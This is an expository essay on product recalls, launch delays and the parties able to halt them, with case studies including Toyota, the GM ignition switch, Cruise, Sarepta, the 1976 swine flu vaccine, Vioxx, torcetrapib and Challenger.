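The European Union requires new car models to be approved before sale, and approval from one national authority is valid in every member state. Features that existing rules do not cover need a special exemption, which can take years. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, reached American customers in 2021, British customers in 2023 and much of the EU in 2024. Tesla opened its Full Self-Driving system, which steers and brakes in city traffic while the driver watches, to all North American buyers in November 2022. Three years later, the Dutch vehicle authority was still assessing it for Europe.

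Meanwhile, American drivers found some of the faults. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the system could break traffic rules at junctions, for example by driving straight on from a turn-only lane. Tesla told NHTSA that it disagreed with the agency's analysis, but it carried out a voluntary recall by sending the cars a software update. European drivers did not face that risk because they did not have the feature. It is unclear whether they were safer overall, because Tesla and its critics still dispute whether the system drives better than the people it assists.

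### Toyota and the word "voluntary"

On 21 January 2010 Toyota recalled about 2.3 million cars in the United States because their accelerator pedals could stick. It had no repair ready, and dealers kept selling the same models. On 26 January it halted sales of eight models, including the Camry and the Corolla, and said it would stop the production lines that built them. These eight models made up more than half of its American sales.

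Toyota presented the halt as a step for its customers. The next day the transport secretary, Ray LaHood, told a Chicago radio station that Toyota had acted "because we asked them to". The Transportation Department's timeline supported his account. NHTSA officials had pressed Toyota about the pedals at a meeting on 19 January, and on 25 January they told the company that the law required it to stop selling the cars even though it had no repair.

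*The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) counts a recall as voluntary only if NHTSA had not opened an investigation before the company acted. Toyota's pedal recall was voluntary by that definition, because NHTSA did not open its formal inquiry into the pedals until February. The sales halt was much less voluntary. Toyota kept selling for five days after it admitted the defect, and stopped the day after NHTSA reminded it of the law. Without the reminder, dealers would probably have kept selling until the repair arrived in early February.

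GM, Ford and Hyundai immediately offered Toyota owners about $1,000 to switch, and Toyota's American sales in January 2010 fell 16% from a year earlier. Toyota estimated that the recalls and lost sales cost it about $2 billion. It had sent its European distributors a repair for sticking pedals in September 2009, and NHTSA fined it $16.4 million, then the legal maximum, for reporting the defect at least four months late. The fine was less than 1% of the $2 billion, so a company that looked only at money had little reason to report on time.

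Four years later, Toyota paid a much larger penalty, $1.2 billion, to settle a criminal charge after the Justice Department found that the company had hidden what it knew about unintended acceleration. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) puts the death toll at 89, but that figure comes from complaints to NHTSA. A later federal investigation concluded that in many of the crashes the driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

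### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors engineers knew by 2004 that the ignition switch in some of the company's small cars turned too easily, but no regulator pushed the company to fix it quickly. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of position, which shut off the engine and power steering and stopped the airbags from inflating. In 2005 GM considered several fixes and rejected them as too slow or too expensive, although a better switch would have cost about a dollar a car, according to its own documents. It told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings.

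GM had classified the problem as an inconvenience to customers because the engineers handling it did not connect the switch with the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch for new cars without changing the part number, so colleagues who later investigated why older cars crashed more often compared switches that appeared identical in the records. GM began its recall in February 2014, about ten years after it learned of the fault, and soon extended it to 2.6 million cars. By August 2015, according to Cho and colleagues, the switch was linked to 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

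NHTSA missed the defect too. Its staff considered a formal investigation in 2007 and 2010 and decided against it both times because they saw no clear trend and expected the work to take too long. The office responsible had 57 employees for about 35,000 complaints a year. It also relied on GM for technical information, and its investigators did not understand that the key's position could disable the airbags.

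In May 2014 GM paid NHTSA $35 million for reporting the defect late. This was again the legal maximum, and GM took in that much revenue about every two hours. Congress raised the maximum to $105 million at the end of 2015. That year GM also agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges, and it had set aside $625 million to compensate victims. Better switches for all 2.6 million cars would have cost a few million dollars. Like Boeing, GM would have gained from fixing the problem early but badly underestimated the danger.

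### What makes a company recall

Most recalls don't need an order. Fourteen large car makers carried out 636 recalls in the United States between 2008 and 2016, and NHTSA's involvement prompted only 80 of them. *Who initiates recalls and who cares?* (Rupp and Taylor, 2002) studied the six largest manufacturers from 1980 to 1998 and found that companies were more likely to start the cheap recalls themselves. The government more often initiated large recalls of older models from financially weak companies, and the defects in government-initiated recalls tended to be less hazardous.

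A company might start a recall because it expects the government to order one otherwise, or because the defect is already driving customers away. Ahmet Colak and Robert Bray tried to separate these motives in a 2019 working paper, *Why do automakers initiate recalls?*. They modelled recalls as a game in which car makers and NHTSA each decide when to start one. With a structural model like this, researchers use observed decisions to estimate the costs that would explain them, then change one cost to see how each side's behaviour would differ. According to Cho and colleagues' summary of the result, manufacturers start recalls to avoid consumer complaints rather than government orders.

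This fits the small fines of the period, but the two motives are hard to separate. Complaints also lead NHTSA to investigate, so a company that keeps them down reduces its chance of an order too. Geng (2024) found that manufacturers recall the same models less often in China than in the United States. Weaker enforcement could explain this, and so could buyers hearing less about defects. Chinese buyers in that study mostly ignored recalls, but they bought fewer cars when official media reported a safety recall in America.

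*Before It's Too Late* (Mao, Dong and Lee, 2021) models why companies delay recalls. A manufacturer that notices a possible defect chooses how hard to investigate and when to recall. Early buyers attract later ones until the market fills up, so bad publicity does the most damage early, when most sales still lie ahead. The model predicts that companies delay most when they notice the defect early, when media coverage of a recall would hurt sales badly, and when the profit on each car is large compared with the cost of repairing it. Data from the car industry supported these predictions.

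In the waiting condition, R, the company's loss of trust and sales after a failure, is a reason to hold a product back. After launch, the recall itself damages trust, so the companies that most fear bad publicity may gain the most from keeping quiet. They may also avoid finding out whether a product is defective. Mao, Dong and Lee found that companies inclined to delay investigate less, and even less when the defect is more likely to require a recall.

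The paper suggests four ways for governments to shorten delays: investigate more themselves, design better penalties, require more disclosure and supervise companies more closely. An earlier version concluded that noticing a defect sooner does not necessarily lead to an earlier recall, and that whether it does depends partly on the penalty for delay. A fine capped at $35 million is therefore poorly designed, because once a company expects to pay the maximum, waiting another year to report a defect adds nothing to the fine.

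Announcing a safety investigation can give companies a reason to hide defects. NHTSA announces every investigation it opens, while its British counterpart waits until it has confirmed a defect. Cho and colleagues modelled both policies. When a defect is likely but only moderately harmful, companies have a reason to hide it under either policy. When it would be very harmful but may well not exist, only the American policy gives them a reason to hide it, because an announcement would cut sales even if the suspicion proved wrong. In the model, the American policy left society better off only when defects were very serious, probable and expensive to recall. Cho and colleagues propose keeping investigations confidential when the potential harm is large, or announcing only those that reach a second, more thorough stage. They note that the best-known cover-ups came to light in the United States,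 which fits their model, but American prosecutors may simply be better at finding cover-ups.

Companies also seem to time recalls for reasons unrelated to the defect. *Hiding in the Herd*, a study summarised for the University of Notre Dame by Roddel (2021) in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, found that one company's recall prompts others to announce theirs. The trade magazine FenderBender reported that 73% of recalls in the study fell into clusters, which lasted 34 days on average. A recall announced soon after others attracts less attention and does less damage to the share price. Some clustering would happen anyway, because rival car makers buy parts from the same suppliers.

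Xie found in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing* (2018) that car makers put off large safety recalls when they had to refinance maturing debt. NHTSA did not time its investigations this way, so the companies probably caused the pattern.

Some drug companies also delay recalls. Kim (2023), in *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health*, used the FDA's public database of side effects to compare companies that sold the same drug between 2012 and 2017. Those under the strongest pressure to meet quarterly earnings forecasts were 48% to 77.5% less likely to recall the drug at any given time, and patients reported 10% to 48% more adverse events with their drugs. These reports don't prove that a drug caused the harm, but because the companies sold the same drug, it is unlikely that the slower ones just had safer products. Over the 60 days after a recall, shares in the slowest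 companies did about 13 percentage points worse than shares in the fastest, so investors didn't reward the delay.

### Cruise in October 2023

California regulates driverless taxis more strictly than the federal government regulates cars in general. A company needs state permits to run the taxis without a safety driver, and the state can suspend those permits. In August 2023 the state allowed GM's subsidiary Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city, which it did.

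On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV said Cruise first showed officials video only up to the initial stop. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Lawyers Cruise later hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging.

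The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately. It said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The order applied only in California, but two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere, including in Texas and Arizona, which had much looser rules. Cruise said it wanted to rebuild public trust.

Cruise had no legal duty to stop outside California, so its wider halt looks more voluntary than Toyota's. But its managers had known about the dragging since the day after the accident and had kept the same software on the road in other cities for three weeks. It stopped in late October, after California acted and the public learned what had happened. In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

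The fines came to only about $2 million, but the halt did Cruise far more harm. The chief executive resigned, the company cut about a quarter of its staff, and it never carried paying passengers without a driver again. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and cited the cost and growing competition. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, had kept its permits and continued to expand in San Francisco. California could therefore stop Cruise without depriving the city of driverless taxis, which made the order easier to give. Competition from Waymo also made the order far more damaging to Cruise.

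### Sarepta in July 2025

The FDA had a stronger legal position with Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, but it began by asking the manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, to stop selling it. Duchenne is a fatal disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. Sarepta charged $3.2 million for the single infusion. In March and June 2025, the company disclosed that two teenage patients had died of liver failure after treatment. Both could no longer walk, and patients at that stage are usually heavier and receive larger doses. Sarepta stopped shipping the therapy for such patients in June.

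A third patient's death from liver failure became public in July. He was a 51-year-old man in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same modified virus as Elevidys to carry the gene into cells. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, saying that it had seen no new safety problem in patients who could still walk and would keep supplying them.

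The FDA published its request that Sarepta stop selling Elevidys, and the company's refusal, the same day. It also put clinical holds on Sarepta's trials for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, the disease that the 51-year-old had. To force a halt to sales, the agency would have had to start proceedings against the licence and show that the product endangered health. On Monday 21 July Sarepta agreed to pause all shipments from the following evening.

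Sarepta cited no new medical evidence. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said the company needed to keep a productive relationship with the FDA. It was negotiating a new warning label for Elevidys with the agency and needed its permission to restart the trials. Sarepta was also under pressure because its shares had lost more than a third of their value on the Friday and some hospitals had stopped giving the treatment. But the relationship with the FDA is the best explanation, because nearly everything Sarepta hoped to sell depended on the agency's later decisions. A company with one approved product and no other business before the regulator might have held out longer.

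Families of boys who could still walk protested because muscle lost during a delay does not come back. On 28 July the FDA recommended lifting the pause for these patients, and Sarepta resumed shipping to them. In November the FDA restricted Elevidys to patients who can walk, close to the limit Sarepta had set for itself in June, and added a black-box warning about liver failure. The FDA's request therefore delayed treatment by about a week for patients the agency still allows to have it.

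## Liability and insurance in vaccines and Vioxx

The FDA could only ask Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. Private insurers have sometimes had more power over a launch, because a company that cannot buy liability insurance may refuse to sell even when the government urges it to. The clearest case is the 1976 US swine flu vaccine.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

In February 1976 a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died after catching a flu virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that the virus had spread to more than 200 other recruits. On 24 March President Ford announced that the government would offer a vaccine to every American, and in April Congress provided $135 million. The plan relied on Merck, Parke-Davis, Wyeth and Merrell, the company that had tried to sell thalidomide in the United States, to make about 200 million doses, with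 the first deliveries in July.

Vaccine makers were already nervous about the courts. In 1974 a federal appeals court had upheld an award of $200,000 to a baby who developed polio after taking Wyeth's oral vaccine. Experts testified that she had probably caught a wild strain. Wyeth had packed a printed warning with every shipment, but the court held that the company should have made sure the warning reached her parents. Manufacturers concluded that they might have to pay for any illness that a jury blamed on a vaccine.

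*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) gives an almost day-by-day account of what happened next. On 8 April Merck's insurer told the company that from 1 July its policy would exclude all costs arising from the swine flu programme, including the cost of defending lawsuits. The other three companies had received similar notices by 1 May. Merck passed the warning on to the health secretary, David Mathews, but its letter focused on the duty to warn patients, and officials did not take the insurance threat literally. On 24 May Merrell's lawyer told them the company would not take part without an indemnity, meaning a government promise to pay any claims against it except those arising from its own negligence.

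The administration sent Congress an indemnity bill on 16 June. On 25 June Leslie Cheek, who represented the insurers' trade association in Washington, telephoned the officials running the programme and told them that none of the manufacturers would have insurance after 30 June or be able to buy it anywhere. The potential liability was "enormous and worse, uncertain", as Neustadt and Fineberg paraphrase it in their chapter *Liability*.

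The companies went on making vaccine but would not bottle it, and by late July 100 million doses sat in vats. At a hearing on 28 June, Representative Henry Waxman asked whether the insurers were using the fear of a pandemic to blackmail the public into paying higher rates, and the committee shelved the bill. The insurers came under heavy pressure and tried to set up a joint pool in late July. According to the chapter *Legislation*, they found companies willing to cover the first losses but none willing to cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer.

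At the start of August, an unknown lung disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For four days swine flu seemed a possible cause. By the time laboratories had ruled it out, a new bill was well on its way through Congress, and Ford signed it on 12 August. The companies had asked for indemnity. The law instead made the federal government the defendant in every injury claim and let it recover its money from any negligent company. With the worst of the risk removed, the insurers sold the manufacturers cover for negligence and collected $8.5 million in premiums. Clinics gave the first injections on 1 October.

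Other problems besides insurance contributed to the delay. Parke-Davis had made two million doses from the wrong virus, a mistake that officials expected to cause a delay of four to six weeks, and nobody had settled the dose for children. But by 21 June trials had shown that the vaccine worked and seemed safe in adults, and manufacturers had already produced it in bulk. The programme's director said on 11 August that it was more than two months behind, and the refusal to bottle the vaccine probably accounts for most of that.

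### Had the insurers been right?

Clinics vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, and swine flu never spread. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By 14 December officials knew of 54 cases in ten states, and 30 of those patients had been vaccinated in the month before they fell ill. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives the accepted estimate that vaccination made the disorder 7.6 times as likely, adding about ten cases per million people vaccinated.

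There were 31 claims by the end of 1976. By December 1978 more than 3,000 people were seeking $3.16 billion, and the government had paid 11 of them a total of $36,600, according to *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Earlier that year the health secretary had announced that patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome would not need to prove negligence, only that the vaccine had caused their illness. In practice the government accepted responsibility for anyone who fell ill within ten weeks of the injection. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) puts total payments by December 1983 at more than $73 million, or less than $2 per person vaccinated.

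The insurers therefore turned out to be wrong about the amount. They had most feared the cost of handling claims, perhaps millions of them, but about 4,000 arrived. However, the $73 million bill was for 45 million people. At the same rate, the planned 200 million doses would have cost about $325 million, more than the $220 million of cover insurers assembled in August. The government also had advantages that a drug company would have lacked, including having its cases heard by judges without juries, which have a reputation for siding with the injured.

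They were right that the courts would be hard to predict. The government won nearly all the cases it contested, but it lost six, some of them on medical theories that most scientists rejected. In one, an appeals court held that Merrell would have been liable under Iowa law because the consent form warned of severe or fatal reactions but did not name the illness the patient developed.

The insurers had no evidence that the vaccine was dangerous. The harm came from a side effect nobody had predicted, and *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* notes that most later estimates for flu vaccines are consistent with no added risk. If the pandemic had arrived in August, many people would have died because of the insurers' refusal. The refusal also hurt the programme's reputation. Sencer and Millar, two former officials who had run the programme, recalled in *Reflections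 on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that the companies' ultimatum persuaded the public that something was wrong with the vaccine. Sencer had lost his job over the affair, so he had reason to blame others, but the ultimatum is unlikely to have reassured anyone.

### Why an insurer says no before a court does

Courts act after someone has been hurt. Until then, a company can hope that nobody will sue or that it will win. An insurer has to decide by a fixed date, often before the product is on sale, and it gains nothing from the launch except the premium. Neustadt and Fineberg noticed that in the spring of 1976 the insurers were the only ones involved with any incentive to assume the worst. The president of one insurance company told them that its junior underwriters, the employees who decide which risks to accept, had raised the alarm because they worried about how a catastrophic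 award would look on their records.

An insurer can cover a large loss if it can estimate the size. If anyone had known in April that claims would come to $2 per person, insurers could have charged a little over $2 a dose, and the government would gladly have paid it. If the cost might be ten cents or fifty dollars, the insurer has to charge a price near the top of the range or refuse coverage. Selling more policies doesn't help much. An insurer with a million drivers can predict its annual bill quite well because car accidents happen independently, but two hundred million doses of one vaccine would share any hidden flaw, so the claims would arrive together.

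The insurers' association gave similar reasons in a memo on 22 July, saying that the legal climate was too unsettled for actuaries to calculate the risk and that the industry had lost more than $7 billion on product liability in the previous two years. In terms of the waiting condition, an insurance premium turns the company's share of future harm into a bill due before launch. When no insurer will quote a premium, the company has to guess at that share and carry all of it. Parke-Davis said it was unwilling to do this.

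### Childhood vaccines and the 1986 law

The pressure soon reached vaccines whose value nobody seriously doubted. In the early 1980s American children received DTP, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). A British study suggested that the pertussis part might cause severe neurological reactions in as many as one child in 100,000, or about thirty American children a year. In *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985), Kitch calculated that the whole market was worth $900,000 a year, with about three million children each taking three doses at roughly ten cents a dose. In 1984 an Idaho jury awarded one child $1.1 million, more than the market's annual value.

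By 1985 the price was $2.80 a dose. Kitch blamed the courts, though he disclosed that his father and brother were partners in the law firm defending a vaccine maker in a similar polio case, in which a jury had awarded $10 million. The National Research Council's figures support him in part. Its 1984 survey of four manufacturers found 166 pending lawsuits, although settlements over the previous ten years had cost them only $2 million. The manufacturers were reacting to what the courts might do next. Several companies had left the market, and the country relied on Lederle for all its oral polio vaccine and most of its DTP. When a batch of Lederle's DTP failed its tests in late 1984, officials had to tell doctors to ration doses.

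Some people doubted that lawsuits were the main reason companies left. An official who had opposed indemnity in 1976 told Neustadt and Fineberg that the number of vaccine makers had been falling for years, for unrelated reasons. Gregory Poland of the Mayo Clinic, quoted in the New York Academy of Sciences' *Are Lawyers the Problem with Flu Vaccines*, pointed to small profits and huge manufacturing costs. Both explanations can be true, because a company that earns little from a vaccine loses little by dropping it. Even a modest threat of lawsuits can then be enough to make it leave.

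Parents of injured children wanted compensation and vaccine manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits, and in November 1986 Congress partly met both demands. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act set up a compensation fund, which a tax on each dose now pays for. A family has to take its claim to a special federal court before it can sue the manufacturer. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the family doesn't have to show that anyone was at fault. A family that rejects the result can still sue, but it cannot win damages for an unavoidable side effect if the company made the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings.

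The economist Amy Finkelstein found in 2004 that three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including this law, were associated with about 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. The fund did not cover a vaccine against Lyme disease that the FDA approved for adults in 1998. Its maker withdrew it a few years later, after class actions alleged that it caused arthritis. The FDA had found no good evidence that it did. Sales were also poor, so the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal.

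Congress later gave the makers of emergency vaccines much broader protection from lawsuits, settling in advance the liability question that had held up the swine flu programme. People injured by these vaccines apply instead to a government scheme, which had paid only 51 claims, totalling nearly $6.5 million, at the time of ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID*. Because manufacturers have little reason to fear lawsuits, nearly all the outside pressure on them to be careful has to come from the FDA.

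### Five cents of polymer

Liability can also stop a product through a company that only sells one of its ingredients. In the 1980s a small American firm called Vitek made the leading jaw implant, using about five cents' worth of polymer from the chemical company DuPont in each one. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had money, though its total revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

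DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. In a survey from the period, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Heart valves and pacemakers needed the same materials.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, used these events to measure the effect on new devices. They counted American medical device patents filed between 1985 and 1995 and compared technologies that were mostly implants with those that were not, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had safety problems of their own. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to non-implant devices. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, so the lawsuits are a more likely cause than an earlier decline. Patents held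 by American firms also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy polymers elsewhere.

The study estimates that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from avoiding implants that might have failed. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they played no part in designing or making the implant, and patenting recovered four to five years later.

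Lawsuits against the company that made a device seem to do less damage, and they bring some benefit. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 large device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a mass lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, a company was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the affected category. Applications recovered afterwards, those in other categories did not fall, and devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. This is much closer to what liability is supposed to do. A device maker can respond to a lawsuit by improving the design, but DuPont had no design to improve and could only stop selling.

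### Vioxx

Liability can stop harmless polymers and useful vaccines, but it did not quickly stop Vioxx, a dangerous painkiller. Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999 as an arthritis drug that was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. To prove this, it ran a trial called VIGOR, which gave about 8,000 patients either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. Merck received the results in March 2000. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, but 20 of them had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

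Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. To account for the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five, far more than aspirin can. No large trial had compared Vioxx with a placebo for long enough to settle the matter, and Merck did not start one to find out. The FDA added the heart attack figures to the label in April 2002. The answer came from a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. After 18 months, patients on Vioxx were having heart attacks and strokes at about twice the rate of patients on a placebo. Outside experts monitoring the trial recommended stopping it, and Merck withdrew Vioxx about a week later, on 30 September 2004.

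By then some 20 million Americans had taken the drug, which brought in $2.5 billion a year, according to *Marketing Mistakes and Successes*. Lawyers set up free telephone numbers to find clients. Merck won most of the cases that reached a jury, and in November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits.

Merck's lawyers must have seen the danger of lawsuits in 2000, and money is part of the reason the company did not withdraw Vioxx then. Merck sold about $11 billion worth of the drug between the VIGOR results and the withdrawal. The settlement and more than $1 billion in legal costs came to roughly half of that, and the pills cost little to make. Even a company that had foreseen all these costs could have made more money by continuing to sell, unless it gave weight to the patients or to its own reputation.

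It was also hard for any one patient to prove that Vioxx had caused their illness. If a drug multiplies the risk of an illness by r, and the extra risk falls evenly on everyone who takes it, the chance that it caused a particular patient's illness is (r − 1)/r. For the swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, r was 7.6 and the chance was 87%. For Vioxx, r was about 2 and the chance was only about 50%, while American civil courts generally require a cause to be more likely than not. Heart attacks are common, and Merck could point to each patient's smoking, weight or age. The VIGOR figures alone would have given 80%, but only if naproxen did not benefit the heart. Merck's explanation that it did therefore protected the company in court as well as in the market, and a proper test could have disproved that explanation. This is a strong example of a pattern Mao, Dong and Lee found among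 car makers, that companies inclined to delay also investigate less.

Withdrawing Vioxx would also have alerted every patient who had had a heart attack that they might be able to sue. Merck's shares lost $33 billion in value in the month after it announced the withdrawal, and most of the lawsuits came after the announcement. No insurer could have forced Merck to withdraw the drug, because it was already on the market and Merck's policies covered only about $630 million of Vioxx claims, or three months of sales. The swine flu insurers could stop a launch because the manufacturers would not begin without new cover.

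Once the placebo trial had ruled out the innocent explanation, selling Vioxx for even another month would have given juries a strong reason to punish Merck, so fear of lawsuits probably helped make the final decision quick. That fear may also have made the decision permanent. In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that Merck could sell Vioxx again with stronger warnings, but Merck already faced hundreds of lawsuits and never brought the drug back.

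## People with the power to say no in drug trials and spaceflight

Merck withdrew Vioxx about a week after the data monitoring board for its polyp trial recommended stopping the trial. Such a board is a group of outside experts who follow a trial's results while the company running it cannot see them. The board could not order Merck to do anything. Two decisions in spaceflight, the launch of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the return of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024, also depended on whether someone could say no and hold to it.

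### How a data monitoring board works

In most large drug trials, patients are assigned at random to get the new drug or not, and neither they nor their doctors know who got it. Company staff don't know either, because the knowledge might affect how they run the trial. But if the drug is killing people, someone has to notice before the trial ends, so the company appoints a board, usually specialists in the disease and a statistician, who have no other stake in the drug. The board meets in closed session to compare deaths and side effects in the two groups. Company staff may join an open session on matters such as recruitment. The FDA advises boards to keep separate minutes of the two sessions and can ask for them after the trial, according to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* (2024).

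The board then recommends that the company continue, change or stop the trial. American rules require a board only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Companies appoint boards for many other trials anyway, especially when patients might die.

Even if a drug does nothing, deaths will rarely split evenly between the groups, so boards need a rule for how big a gap justifies stopping a trial. Suppose a board stops whenever chance alone would produce such a gap less than 5% of the time. It will wrongly stop 5% of trials of a useless but harmless drug if it checks once, and about 19% if it checks ten times. Boards therefore set stricter limits before they see any results. A common rule is to stop early for a benefit only if chance alone would produce such a gap less than 0.1% of the time.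 Many boards accept weaker evidence of harm, such as 1%, because waiting would hurt more patients if the harm is real. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

A company can reject the board's advice, but it would then be giving patients a drug that its own experts think is harming them. Hogan Lovells adds that the reason for a recommendation can trigger a duty to report to the FDA, which can then impose a clinical hold. Board members can resign, and hospitals can pull out of the trial. If more patients died, the company would have to explain to a court why it had continued the trial.

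### Torcetrapib

Pfizer planned to sell torcetrapib combined with Lipitor, its cholesterol drug, which brought in $12 billion a year and could lose patent protection by 2010. Lipitor lowers "bad" cholesterol, and torcetrapib raised the "good" kind. In the main trial, called Illuminate, about 7,500 patients took both drugs and about as many took Lipitor alone. On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib could be among the most important advances in heart disease in decades. Pfizer planned to apply for approval in the second half of 2007, according to CBS News' *Pfizer Ends Cholesterol Drug's Development*, although the trial was due to run until 2009.

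The board reported to Pfizer at the start of each month. On the evening of Friday 1 December, it recommended stopping the trial because 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 on Lipitor alone. *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) reports that Pfizer's chief scientist heard the news at 7 a.m. the next day. The company's leaders held a conference call at 8 a.m. and within three hours decided to stop the trial. By the afternoon Pfizer was notifying about 100 hospitals and clinics, and shortly after 9 p.m. it announced that it had dropped the drug, on which it had spent at least $800 million.

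The evidence behind this decision was strong but not overwhelming. The two groups were the same size, so if torcetrapib had made no difference, each of the 133 deaths would have been equally likely to fall in either group. The expected number in each group would be 66.5, with a standard deviation of √133 / 2, or about 5.8. The torcetrapib group had 15.5 more deaths than expected, or 2.7 standard deviations. Chance produces a split at least that uneven about 0.7% of the time. A 1% limit requires a gap of about 30 deaths between the groups, and the actual gap was 31. The 0.1% limit that boards commonly use when deciding whether to stop a trial for benefit would have required a gap of 38, so under that limit the trial would have continued.

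Monthly checks also gave the board many chances of a false alarm, so the true probability of one was above 0.7%, though probably still only a few percent. Other results made a false alarm less likely. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported 25% more heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events on torcetrapib, a gap that chance would produce about once in a thousand trials. In the final figures, the risk of death was 58% higher, with a plausible range of 14% to 119%.

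Nobody without the board's tables would have seen the problem. Torcetrapib raised good cholesterol by 72% and cut bad cholesterol by 25%, as Pfizer had hoped. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* gives the increase in mortality as 0.4 percentage points, which no doctor could notice in a few dozen patients. The board also did not need to know why patients were dying. The drug raised blood pressure, which seemed the obvious explanation, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose most had a lower death rate than the others.

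Pfizer gave up less by obeying the board than the $800 million suggests, because it had already spent that money and the FDA was very unlikely to approve a drug with these results. It also avoided lawsuits like those Merck faced over Vioxx, because it had not started selling the drug. The board mainly made Pfizer stop sooner. Without the board, Pfizer would have kept giving torcetrapib to thousands of patients, and might have applied to sell it before anyone compared deaths between the trial's two groups.

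Safety boards do not always stop a trial that shows signs of harm. In late 1999 the board of Merck's VIGOR trial saw that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. It let the trial continue, and the trial finished a few months later. The board's chairman owned Merck shares, which may not have influenced him but is a good reason to choose a different chairman.

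### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets from steel segments and sealed the joints with rubber rings called O-rings. At ignition, a ring had to move into place within a fraction of a second to keep burning gas from escaping. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to move, and one Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, published the testimony of Boisjoly and most of the others involved.

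On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard a forecast of about 26°F (−3°C) at the Florida launch site for the next morning. On the coldest previous launch, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had leaked past the first ring in two joints, leaving the grease jet black, according to Boisjoly. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, told NASA that he could not recommend a launch either.

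At that point Thiokol had a veto. George Hardy, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. NASA's managers therefore argued with Thiokol instead of overruling it. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch. He later confirmed the gist of a remark attributed to him, that such a rule might mean waiting until April to launch.

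Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, its senior manager in Utah, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again and gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Four managers, including Lund, then decided in favour of launching. Lund later explained that he was used to proving to NASA that the boosters were ready to fly, but that night he was trying to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't.

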